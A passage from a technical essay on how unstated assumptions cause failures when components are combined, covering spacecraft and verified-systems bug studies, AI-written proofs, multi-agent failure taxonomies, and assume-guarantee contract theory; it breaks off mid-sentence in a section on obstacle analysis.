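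Nobody knows whether this is what happened, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The explanation rests on tests that engineers ran on the ground afterwards. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the review board considered plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. Mars Polar Lander is therefore good evidence that the design contained an unstated false assumption, but weaker evidence that the assumption destroyed the lander.

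### Larger samples of errors

Two famous accidents are a poor sample, because engineers keep retelling them as lessons about assumptions. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined 387 errors found during integration and system testing of the software for two other spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that Lutz classified as ones that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system.

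The second of these sources is close to what the claim describes. The first is broader, since a document can also leave out a requirement, which is a gap in R, not E. One advantage of the sample over accident reports is that testers found these errors before anything crashed, so ordinary checks on the combined system were able to expose them.

In 1995, David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom described building a tool for software designers out of four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for passing messages between tools, and a mechanism for calling procedures on other computers. They expected this to take six months and one person-year, but their first, sluggish prototype took two years and nearly five person-years. They blamed the overrun on architectural mismatch, their term for conflicting assumptions that the packages made about the system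 around them. Several packages, for example, were written as if they would control the main loop, where the program waits for the next event. A program with one main loop can't give several packages control of it at once.

Garlan and his colleagues returned to the subject in 2009 and found that reuse was "still so hard", in the words of their title. Their original figures come from a single project and compare the actual effort with the team's own estimate. Programmers often underestimate work for other reasons, so the extra four person-years cannot all be attributed to mismatched assumptions.

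### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Formally verified software offers a better test, since a proof needs premises. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. Each came with computer-checked proofs that cover the protocol the servers use to coordinate, but not the shim layer, the code that connects the protocol to the operating system and the network.

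Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, wrote down assumptions that the systems seemed to make, and tried to break them. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made calls to the operating system fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. The search for protocol bugs alone was part of an effort of more than eight months. They found 16 bugs:

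| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | Chapar applies a duplicated packet twice, so an old value can overwrite a newer one |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | Verdi erases its old snapshot of the data before the new one is safely on disk |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A server that is more than 500,000 requests behind makes the leading server run out of stack memory |
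| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to execute the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

All 16 bugs were at the boundary between the verified parts and something else, and none was in a protocol. Most of this boundary code is only a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

Finding no protocol bugs is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how common such bugs are in unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs concerned protocols. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one protocol bug among 16. However, most of the 555 bugs were in management tools, storage engines and other parts that the research systems mostly lacked. Only 58 were in communication, recovery, logging or protocols,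 and protocol bugs made up about a fifth of those. At that rate, if proofs made no difference, one would expect two or three protocol bugs alongside the 11 shim-layer bugs. This is only a rough guide, because Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to violated assumptions, but only some of those assumptions had been stated. When they reported that Chapar mishandled lost and duplicated packets, its developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if the "explicit communication properties" in their model hold. The shim layer sent packets by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them, so those properties did not hold. As with Parnas's napkin, the premise was written down and false, but this one had never been true of the code. The proof required stating the premise, but nobody had checked it against the shim.

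Other bugs fit the original claim well. Verdi's shim layer relied on one call to the operating system always returning a client's whole request, but the call may return only part of it. The shim also treated any failure to open a snapshot file as a sign that the file did not exist. The operating system can refuse to open an existing file, for example when too many files are open, and Verdi then started up without some of its data. This is another case of closure, because the code treated one known cause of a failed call as the only one. Both assumptions would have been easy to refute from a description of the operating system if they had been written down.

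A bug in Chapar shows how much the second and third conditions can depend on other people's documentation. The server used a library function to prepare messages for sending. If a message was too large, the function failed but kept the beginning of it in an internal buffer, and could attach it to the next message. The library's documentation didn't mention this, so reading it would not have helped Chapar's developers, but a test with an oversized message would have.

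At least two of the 16 are hard to count as assumptions about the environment. In one, a programmer typed the wrong variable name in a check, so the check could never fail. The other is a gap in what IronFleet's specification requires of the server. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still passed verification. They consider this a bug because most applications expect each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers disagree, and say they knew the specification did not promise that.

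### Programs that AI models write and prove

AI models now write both code and its proofs, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when the pieces are combined. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks each function against its precondition and postcondition. They built programs from two to five functions, where each function's output was the next one's input. Then they deleted the preconditions and postconditions and asked 13 models to supply new ones that the verifier would accept.

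In the later conference version of *Local Success Does Not Compose*, the best model succeeded on 2% of the chained programs when given eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%. On older benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues analysed 900 failures from the first version and attributed 353 of them (39%) to conditions that were too weak, too strong or otherwise unsuited to the neighbouring function. In a typical case, one function adds up the digits of a number, and the next requires a non-negative input. The model does not state that the sum is never negative, so the verifier rejects the program.

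This program would run correctly every time, because digits never add up to a negative number. The entailment still fails because the verifier may use only what the first function's postcondition states. The lift example is similar, since the lift stops at the right floor but relies on an unrecorded coasting distance. The benchmark therefore shows that models leave out statements that other components need and that a verifier detects the omissions, but not that the combined programs misbehave.

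The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Results on single functions have improved since. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark, the best model at first succeeded about 68% of the time, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found that newer models do substantially better.

Models still find it harder to complete proofs for chains of functions than for single functions. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) linked verified Rust functions, removed the postconditions and proof annotations, and asked models to restore them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol completed 94% of the proofs for one function, 69% for chains of two, 35% for chains of three and none for chains of ten. If its chance of success on each function had been independent of the others, it would have completed about 88% for chains of two and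 83% for chains of three. The verifier accepted 19 of its answers for chains of ten, but each left out required parts of the specification and so proved something about a simpler program. Fang and colleagues did not test newer models, which may do better.

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues is closer to an interaction failure. They asked models to repair two or three bugs in the same files at once. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired every bug it was given alone, but succeeded on only 86.5% of pairs and 78.6% of groups of three. Whenever the bugs in a failed group had each been tested separately, the model had repaired all of them. Fang and colleagues think that a repair for one bug can disturb the code that another repair depends on. They also note that the model had to find several causes from one list of failing tests without knowing how many causes there were, so interference may not account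 for the whole drop.

*VERDICT* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved real programs of more than 20,000 lines free of runtime errors, where earlier automated methods had managed roughly 1,000. The agents work in parallel, relying on assumptions about functions that other agents have yet to verify, and then reconcile the results. A program without runtime errors can still do the wrong thing, but the result suggests that a model's difficulty with chains depends partly on how the work is organised.

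### Teams of AI agents

Studies of AI agents that work together come with percentages that look as if they answer the question directly. In 2025 Mert Cemri and others published MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure in such systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives its results for more than 200 records of agents at work: 41.8% specification issues, 36.9% misalignment between agents and 21.3% problems with checking the result. (*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 records, for which the shares may differ.)

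The category that accounts for 41.8% of failures covers more than incomplete specifications. It also includes agents that repeat completed steps and agents that lose track of the conversation. An agent that forgets what it has read is not working correctly by itself, so its failure isn't an interaction failure in the sense used here. The other two categories also include failures of individual agents. To count interaction failures, researchers would first have to test each agent alone, then look only at the runs in which every agent did its own job.

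*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that belong to different people and keep their information private. Some of the new failures cannot occur in a team with a shared workspace. Others count as failures only depending on whose side one takes, since an act that is loyal to one agent's owner can harm the other's. A longer list of assumptions would not settle these conflicts, just as it would not settle the telephone customers' disagreement about whether a number should stay secret.

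### The HACMS quadcopter

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the HACMS programme to protect vehicles from hackers. The programme is the best-known evidence that a vehicle full of verified and unverified parts need not be easy to attack, even if verified parts tend to fail where they meet unverified ones. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what happened to a small commercial quadcopter.

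The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicle and its source code. They could connect to it in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves. Researchers then rebuilt most of the software, about 80,000 lines. After 16 months they gave the attackers the new version for another six weeks, again with all the source code and documents, and the attackers did not get in.

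The new design did not depend on programmers remembering what each component assumed. Several of its features forced the assumptions to be true:

- The researchers wrote much of the code in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. A component could therefore rely on no other component overwriting its data by accident, much as the frame rule of separation logic requires.
- They proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or that lacks the right credentials. The flight software could then safely assume that its commands came from the operator.
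- A tool called AGREE checked system properties from written statements of what each component assumes and guarantees.
- Another tool generated the code that connects the components from a model of the whole system. Connecting code is where Fonseca and colleagues found 11 of their 16 bugs, and all three of their systems had custom-built shim layers.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than an accident report, because the researchers changed something and watched the result. It is also consistent with the claim about assumptions, since the failures disappeared once the design enforced them. But the researchers also replaced the processor, the operating system and much of the code. Nobody tested a version with equally good components and ordinary connections, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from enforcing the assumptions.

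The result is also about security, since the attackers were trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and would have had no reason to report two features that worked against each other in normal flight. The programme assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks. The proof that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message applies only to messages that reach the quadcopter, so jamming the radio would not contradict it. Even this vehicle relied on assumptions about its environment that nothing enforced, but its designers had written them down.

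### Hindsight

Much of this evidence starts from a failure, and one can always name a false assumption afterward, as the sentence S₁ → R₁ showed. Mars Polar Lander is an example. If the engines shut down early, the designers assumed that only the ground could trigger the sensors. If the lander hit a steep slope, they assumed that the ground would be level enough. If the parachute came down on top of the lander, a cause that Young also mentions, they assumed that it would drift clear. Investigators don't know which of these happened, and since each explanation would include a false assumption, the fact that they all do is not evidence for anything.

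To show that unwritten assumptions are more dangerous than written ones, a study has to compare the assumptions that caused failures with those that did no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system rests on 1,000 unwritten assumptions and 20 written ones, and that nine of the unwritten ones and one of the written ones prove false, each causing a failure. Unwritten assumptions would be behind 90% of the failures, but only 0.9% of the unwritten assumptions would have caused one, against 5% of the written ones. This wouldn't mean that writing assumptions down is harmful, since engineers may write down the ones they already doubt. A study that looks only at the ten failures can't distinguish this system from one in which unwritten assumptions are much more dangerous than written ones.

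The Ariane report contains a very small comparison of this sort. The engineers left three variables unprotected for similar reasons, and the board found the reasoning faulty for only one of them, the horizontal bias. Even that assumption had held on every Ariane 4 flight that used the unit. A reviewer in 1995 who objected to all three would have been wrong about two, as far as anyone knows, and one who objected to every assumption of this type in a whole rocket would have been wrong far more often. The board notes that reviews in such a programme deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. These rarely appear in lists of cases.

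Fonseca and colleagues came closer to a fair test because they wrote down assumptions first and then tried to violate them. They reported only the bugs, not how many assumptions held, so their study doesn't provide the missing rate.

Some AI-written code contains unstated assumptions that have not yet caused harm. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) examines a small function from VibeOS, an AI-generated project, that reads four bytes from memory. The function is safe only if all four bytes are available to read, but the source code does not state this requirement. As long as every caller meets it, the program works and the omission does not show up in bug reports. The paper therefore has to use an invented chain of callers to show what checking the requirement would involve. Similarly, in the 353 failures in the Dafny study, the verifier rejected conditions written for correct programs.

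To count cases like these, researchers could list the unwritten assumptions of a set of components before anything fails, leave the components in service for some years, and then compare the failures with the list. Making the list would be the hard part, because the assumptions that matter most may be the ones nobody thinks of until the failure.

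## Contracts that state what a component assumes and guarantees

Engineers can list what a component assumes in its interface, next to its inputs and outputs, and check the list against the other components before combining them. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, recommend this to industries such as car and aircraft manufacture, where one company assembles subsystems that others have designed. They say a recurrent reason for failures between customer and supplier is an incomplete description of the conditions of use, such as interference through shared resources. Industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European project that developed such methods, reported that contracts substantially improved their requirements, but this is the opinion of participating companies and not a count of failures avoided.

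### What other programs may do in the meantime

Cliff Jones developed an early version of these contracts in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time and share variables. A specification of the form {P} C {Q} leaves out what other programs may do while program C is running. *Deriving Specifications of Dependable Systems* (2010) illustrates this with a program that finds the smallest number in a set. If another program inserts a smaller number partway through the search, the answer can be wrong even though both programs work.

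Jones added two conditions, which *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) writes as

{p, r} c {g, q}

The precondition p and postcondition q are as before. The rely condition r describes the changes that c tolerates from other programs, and the guarantee condition g describes the changes that c itself makes. Both r and g relate the state before a single step to the state after it.

The search could have the rely condition set′ ⊆ set, where set′ is the set after a step, so that other programs may remove numbers but not add any. (This condition and the rest of the example are invented.) *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) specifies that a rely condition must be reflexive and transitive, because other programs may take no steps or many between two steps of the search. This condition is both, since the result is still a subset if other programs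 remove nothing or remove three numbers one after another.

If the program tolerates removals, it can no longer guarantee that its answer is in the set, because another component may remove the smallest number just after the search reads it. It can still guarantee that no remaining number is smaller than the answer, because any number left at the end was there throughout and the search compared it with the others. Writing down r therefore makes the author work out what the program can guarantee while other components are running.

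To combine two programs, engineers check that each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition. They can tell without running anything that a program that only deletes numbers passes and one that adds numbers fails. The staircase lamp also fails, because its controller relies on nobody else turning the lamp off, and the timer's guarantee has to allow the timer to turn it off at eleven o'clock.

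Researchers are still extending the method, most recently in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025). The *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) from ARIA, a British research agency, lists it among the techniques that might be incorporated into a language for specifying world models, which are formal descriptions of how part of the world behaves.

### Contracts as pairs of sets

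A power supply does not take steps in a shared memory, so physical components need something more general. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, start from runs. A run gives every variable a complete history, such as the course of a voltage over a day. A contract is a pair (A, G), in which the assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of runs. A component M is also a set of runs, the ones it allows. It implements the contract if

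M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component M satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if every run that M allows and that fits A also fits G. This is close to Zave and Jackson's E, S ⊢ R, with A in place of E, M in place of S and G in place of R. In practice, the difference is that A stays with the component when it is reused. Engineers could reuse the lift controller's specification in another building without the figure of 8 inches for coasting, but its contract would include that figure, provided somebody had written it in.

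When A fails, the component may do anything, so the condition can also be written as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. Two contracts with the same assumption but different guarantees therefore have the same implementations if the guarantees differ only where the assumption fails. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A removes this ambiguity and puts the contract in saturated form. All the formulas below are for saturated contracts.

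A contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if

A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

A component that meets the refined contract can replace one that met the original, because it works in at least the same environments and guarantees at least as much. Suppose the contract for the lift's old brake arrangement guaranteed a coasting distance between 7.75 and 8.75 inches, the range in which the controller stops the car well enough. The new brake's contract would not refine that one, even though stopping the car in 5 inches instead of 8 looks like an improvement, because "at most 6 inches" is not a subset of that range. Comparing the two contracts would have shown the mismatch.

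When two components operate together, their contracts combine into one:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The first line combines the guarantees. In the second, A excludes only the runs in which both components keep their guarantees but at least one of their assumptions fails. The environment has to prevent these runs because the two components do not prevent them for each other. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own.

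### A power supply and a sensor

In an invented example, one firm sells a power supply and another sells a temperature sensor. The supply assumes nothing and guarantees a voltage *v* between 4.8 and 5.2 volts. The sensor assumes *v* is between 4.75 and 5.25 volts and guarantees an error of at most one degree. In saturated form, the sensor guarantees that the error is at most one degree or *v* is outside its assumed range.

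If both components meet their guarantees, the voltage is between 4.8 and 5.2, so the sensor's assumption holds. A therefore doesn't need to exclude any runs, so the combined system assumes nothing about the rest of the world and guarantees an error of at most one degree.

Now let the supply's maker widen the range, perhaps to use cheaper parts:

| The supply guarantees | Within 4.75–5.25 V? | What the rest of the world must prevent |
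|---|---|---|
| 4.80–5.20 V | yes, with 0.05 V to spare at each end | nothing |
| 4.75–5.25 V | yes, with nothing to spare | nothing |
| 4.70–5.30 V | no | voltages from 4.70 up to 4.75 and from above 5.25 to 5.30 |

Nothing outside the two components can ensure the assumption in the last row, because the supply alone determines *v*. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone handle such internal variables by replacing A with ∀*v* A and G with ∃*v* G. The assumption must then hold for whatever value the supply produces. The assumption in the last row does not, so no environment satisfies the combined contract and the two components are incompatible.

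An engineer who connects the two devices on a bench may find nothing wrong, because that particular supply may always deliver 5.0 volts. As with the lift's coasting distance, the check depends only on the written statements, so it fails even before a batch of supplies arrives that delivers 4.71 volts.

In other cases, restricting the input from outside can prevent the mismatch. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that computes combined contracts, and gives the example of two buffers in series. The first accepts an input *i* of at most 2 and guarantees an output no larger than *i*. The second assumes that its input is at most 1. An input of 1.5 meets the first buffer's assumption but may break the second's. The program therefore returns a contract for the pair that assumes *i* ≤ 1. This contract omits the value passed between the buffers, so its assumption is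 about an input the user controls.

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. Given a contract C for the whole system and a contract C′ for a part they already have, the quotient C/C′ is the least demanding contract for the missing part. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the formula

C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

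If the system's contract guarantees an error of at most one degree with no assumptions, and the sensor is the part already in hand, the guarantee in the quotient has two pieces. In G ∩ A′, the voltage is in range and the error is at most one degree. In ¬(A ∩ G′), the sensor violates its own guarantee, which can happen only when the voltage is in range and the error is more than one degree. Together they cover every run with the voltage in range, so the missing part must deliver 4.75 to 5.25 volts. We can derive this requirement from the formula without guessing that the missing part is a power supply.

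The Pacti paper does the same for a car that has to recognise pedestrians at a crosswalk. The required probability that the whole system behaves safely depends on the distance, and the controller's contract gives the probability of safe behaviour as a function of how reliably the detector recognises pedestrians. Taking the quotient shows that the detector must recognise about 96% of them at the shortest distance in the model. That figure is a rate on a test set, and neither contract has a variable for the further assumption that real streets resemble the test set. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the quotient to define what one party delegates to another in system design.

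### Guarantees that depend on each other

No real power supply holds its voltage under every load. A more realistic contract would guarantee the voltage only while the sensor draws at most 100 milliamps. The sensor may guarantee to stay below 100 milliamps only while its voltage is in range, so each guarantee depends on the other.

Write V for the runs in which the voltage is in range throughout, and I for those in which the current is. The formulas for combining contracts give the guarantee

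(V ∩ I) ∪ (¬V ∩ ¬I)

and the assumption V ∪ I. The pair guarantees that both quantities stay in range or neither does. The voltage could collapse while the sensor draws far too much current, and both firms would have kept their contracts.

It seems that two components can safely rely on each other's guarantees, because one of the two would have to go wrong first. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) made this argument precise with two small programs. One repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. Each program guarantees that the variable it writes is always 0, assuming that the variable it reads is always 0.

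Abadi and Lamport read such a contract to mean that if the environment has satisfied the assumption up to moment *n*, the component satisfies its guarantee up to moment *n* + 1. It then follows by induction that both variables stay 0 forever. Both are 0 at the first moment. If both have been 0 up to moment *n*, each program's assumption has held up to then, so each guarantee holds up to moment *n* + 1 and both variables are still 0.

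The extra moment rules out runs in which both components break their guarantees at the same time. Plain implications, "if *d* is always 0, so is *c*" and the reverse, would both be true of a run in which *c* and *d* jump to 7 together. Abadi and Lamport had used plain implications in an earlier paper. The stricter reading doesn't make contracts harder to implement, because a program could exploit the looser one only by predicting that its environment was about to break the assumption.

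The same two programs can be given different guarantees. The first now guarantees that *c* will eventually equal 1, assuming that *d* eventually will, and the second guarantees that *d* will, assuming that *c* will. Each program meets its contract because it copies the other's variable into its own. But together they copy 0 back and forth, and neither variable ever equals 1.

The induction fails here because "eventually 1" has no first moment of violation, since a 1 might still arrive later at any point in the run. "Always 0" is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a particular moment. Similarly, if a shop ships goods only after payment and the customer pays only after delivery, nothing happens, even though neither breaks a promise.

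Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem therefore requires each component's assumption to follow from the assumption about the outside world and the safety part of the components' guarantees, which is the part that a finite piece of a run could violate. The guarantee that *c* will eventually equal 1 has no safety part, so a proof can't use it to establish what the other program assumes. Components may still guarantee that something eventually happens, as long as the proof doesn't use those guarantees to support another component's assumption.

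The theorem's induction requires both the voltage and the current to be in range at the start, but a supply begins at zero volts. The sensor's contract then does not limit its current, and if the sensor draws 300 milliamps while starting up, the supply's contract does not require it to reach 4.8 volts. The two firms would need a separate agreement about the first few milliseconds.

Abadi and Lamport also found an assumption that neither of two specifications contained. They wanted to prove that two queues of N places, one feeding the other, act as a single queue of 2N + 1 places. In the style of specification they used, the large queue's specification lets only one component's outputs change at a time. But neither small queue's specification mentions the far end of the other queue, so together they allow changes at both ends of the combined queue in the same instant. The proof works only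 with an added premise that this never happens. Engineers who split a system themselves can build this premise into the parts, but those who combine finished components without changing them have to state it separately.

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proves that any compositional rule for circular cases must miss some true conclusions if it never approves a false one. Tools handle circular cases in different ways. Pacti, as Incer and Badithela's group described it in 2023, returns an error if each component's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so it would not combine the sensor with the supply under the load-dependent contract. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) adjusts the contracts instead. For two connected subsystems, it computes which disturbances each can withstand, strengthens the other's guarantee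 to stay within them, and repeats. If the guarantees stop changing, the two contracts fit each other. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) bases its contracts on conditions that hold at every step, so it handles only safety properties.

### Components that some environment can reconcile

In 2001, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced the interface automaton, a different kind of interface that puts assumptions and guarantees in one diagram. The diagram consists of states joined by arrows, and each arrow represents an input the component accepts or an output it can produce. If a state has no arrow for some input, the component assumes the input will not arrive in that state.

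Henzinger's slides *Interface-based Design 4* show a component that takes a message from a client and sends it over a network. If the network acknowledges the message, the component reports "ok". If the network rejects it, the component tries once more, and after a second rejection it reports "fail". The client can send a message and receive "ok" but cannot accept "fail", so the combined diagram contains an error state in which the component reports "fail".

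The two are still compatible by de Alfaro and Henzinger's definition, because they can work together in at least one environment, a network that never rejects the same message twice. The automaton for the pair omits the arrow for the second rejection. The gap in the client's diagram has thus become a condition on the network that neither designer wrote.

A pessimistic definition, which suits a finished system, would reject the pair because it requires every environment to avoid the error. The optimistic definition suits a system that still lacks parts, since the missing parts may avoid the error. But compatibility in the optimistic sense guarantees little by itself. If a network rejects one attempt in ten, independently, about one message in a hundred will fail twice and leave the client stuck. The engineers have to read the new condition and check whether their network meets it.

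The 2007 theory of contracts is optimistic in the same sense, since under it components are incompatible only if every environment violates some assumption. The sensor and the supply with the widest range are incompatible even by this definition.

Interface automata give omissions a fixed meaning. The lamp controller's two laws of change left open whether anything else could turn the lamp off, so readers had to supply that assumption. A missing arrow in an interface automaton is an assumption even if the designer never thought about it, and software can compare it with what the other component does. This works for every input the diagram could have shown.

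### A condition that neither contract contained

Tools such as OCRA and AGREE, which the quadcopter's designers used, check contracts that engineers have written for a system and its parts. Pacti computes the system's contract from the contracts of its parts, but at first it could not express conditions about time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to conditions that hold at the start, at every moment or infinitely often.

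The main example is an emergency braking system. A supervisor receives the distance *d* to an obstacle and sends the vehicle a speed. The road counts as urgent when the obstacle is within 10 metres, as a warning up to 15 metres, and as clear beyond that. On a clear road, the supervisor may command any speed between *d*/10 and *d*/5 metres per second. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving specifies at least 2 metres per second. At 16 metres, the supervisor may command 1.6 metres per second, which violates that assumption.

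Neither contract mentions this problem. Pacti derives the least restrictive condition that prevents it: the road is clear only if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away. But the supervisor already assumes that the road is clear whenever the obstacle is more than 15 metres away. Together, the two conditions mean that the obstacle is never strictly between 15 and 20 metres away.

A car rolling slowly towards a parked lorry will break that assumption. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so this is not a defect in a real car. The software produced the missing condition, along with a quotient for the supervisor, in a median of 0.93 seconds. Someone who knows about roads still has to recognise that the condition cannot hold, and then extend the warning zone to 20 metres or change the commands.

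Before they started, Narter and colleagues had to repair by hand one assumption in the case study they adapted. The assumption was that the urgent signal and the warning signal would each be off infinitely often. This allowed the signals to alternate forever, so that one was always on and the car never moved. The new contract assumes that both are off at the same time infinitely often.

The extended Pacti does not always find the exact answer, because the form it uses cannot always express that answer. When it doesn't, it returns a stricter assumption or a weaker guarantee than necessary, and a stricter assumption can make it reject components that would have worked together. On nontrivial random test problems, the operation that produces assumptions was exact 35.3% of the time, and the one that produces guarantees was exact 78.6% of the time. None of 16,000 test results was unsound. The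 extended Pacti can also be slow. In one family of tests with yes-or-no variables, going from two internal variables to six raised the time from 0.06 to 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. Tests with linear conditions on numbers took less than a second.

### Variables that nobody declared

All these checks compare statements about the variables declared in the interfaces. Suppose the heating component declares the temperature and the state of the fan, and the burglar alarm declares the sensor's signal and the call to the police. The two contracts share no variables, so neither constrains the other's. If each contract has a possible environment by itself, the pair has one too, because values that suit the heating can be combined with values that suit the alarm. The pair therefore passes the check whatever the fan does to the sensor, because neither contract declares movement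 as a variable.

Declaring movement helps even if only one firm does it. Suppose the alarm's contract lists movement as an input and assumes that only burglars cause it, while the heating contract still omits it. Pacti would treat movement as something the rest of the world controls and would find the two contracts compatible. But the assumption about burglars would remain in the combined contract, where an installer could read it and realize that the ceiling fan also causes movement. As in Classen's trial, the software itself can find the conflict only if the fan's description also mentions movement, under the same name.

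Using numbers does not prevent this. The first row of the voltage table passes by a wide margin, but the sensor's readings may still be wrong if both firms mean the average voltage and rapid fluctuations around it disturb the sensor.

Benveniste and his coauthors, in their 2018 monograph, want contracts to make it mandatory to spell out implicit assumptions. A company can require an assumptions entry in every contract, but "none" is a valid entry, and software processes it like any other. The power supply's contract listed "none" at first, and it passed the check without stating how much current the sensor would draw.

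## Finding unstated assumptions and the limits of the search

The makers of the power supply could write "none" because nobody had thought about the load. Some methods depend less on what people think of. They work out from a component's design and its requirement what the environment would have to do for the component to meet that requirement.

### Calculating the weakest assumption

Engineers typically check a software component against every possible environment, although it only has to work in some of them, as Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, pointed out in 2002. Their method calculates which ones. The result is the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the environment under which a component still meets its requirement. If M is the component and A its weakest assumption, then for every environment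 N

M ∥ N satisfies R if and only if N satisfies A

where M ∥ N means that the two run together.

An invented burglar alarm shows how the calculation works. After the owner arms it, the alarm waits a short while so that the owner can leave, and then it watches for movement. To keep the model small, suppose that no burglar ever comes, so the requirement is simply that the alarm never calls the police. The table gives the alarm's next state after each event:

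| State | Owner arms it | Owner disarms it | Fan starts | What the alarm does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Waiting | Off | Off | nothing |
| Waiting | Waiting | Off | Waiting | goes to Watching when the delay ends |
| Watching | Watching | Off | Triggered | nothing |
| Triggered | – | – | – | calls the police at once |

The method has four steps:

1. Add an error state, which the model enters when the requirement fails. Here the call to the police leads from Triggered to the error state.
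2. Hide the steps that the environment can neither see nor prevent, which are the end of the delay and the call. Since nothing outside can stop a triggered alarm from calling, Triggered now counts as an error too.
3. Merge the states that the environment cannot tell apart. Once the owner has armed the alarm, it may be Waiting or Watching, and nobody outside knows which. An event leads to an error from the merged state if it does so from either of the two. The fan is harmless during the delay but not after it, so starting the fan now leads to an error.
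4. Delete the error state and every arrow that leads to it.

Two states remain, Off and Armed. The owner may arm and disarm the alarm at any time, and the fan may start while the alarm is off, but not between arming and disarming. This is the weakest assumption, and nobody had to think of it. (Where a component refuses some event, the full method allows the environment anything afterwards, because the combined system never gets that far.)

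The result depends on what the interface shows. If a light came on when the delay ended, the environment could distinguish Waiting from Watching, and the assumption would allow the fan to start at any time before then. A designer can therefore make a component easier to combine with others by showing more of its state.

In a longer version of the paper, Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and Barringer (2005) list three possible outcomes. The component may meet its requirement in every environment, in none, or only in some. In the third case, the method returns an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which it does. The merging step can take a lot of computation, because *n* states can form up to 2ⁿ sets, or about a million for a component with 20 states.

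### Deviations that a design tolerates

Kang (2023), in *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, asks how engineers analyzing secure systems know what they are assuming, and what happens if an assumption is wrong. The weakest assumption helps answer both questions. Suppose the alarm's designers expected an owner who arms it once on leaving, disarms it once on returning, and starts the fan only when at home. The weakest assumption also allows an owner who arms the alarm twice in a row or disarms it when it is already off. The design tolerates these deviations, but not a thermostat that starts the fan while the owner is out.

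Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define robustness as the set of environmental deviations under which a system keeps a desired property. They describe a technique for computing this set and apply the technique to network protocols and safety-critical interfaces. Engineers can then compare the robustness of two designs that both work in the expected environment. For example, an alarm that needs a second sensor to confirm a break-in might also tolerate the fan, which no test in the expected environment would reveal.

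*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) presents a method for computing the largest set of deviations that a system can withstand. The method avoids trying every set, which is impractical because 20 possible deviations already form more than a million sets.

One of Kang's examples is an attack on a voting machine in which voters walk away. An engineer who had never considered careless voters could find this deviation by computation, provided the model of the voter includes walking away.

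### Working back from a failure

Obstacle analysis, which Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed around 2000, starts from the requirement and asks how it could fail. An obstacle O to a requirement R is a condition with two properties:

- E, O ⊢ ¬R
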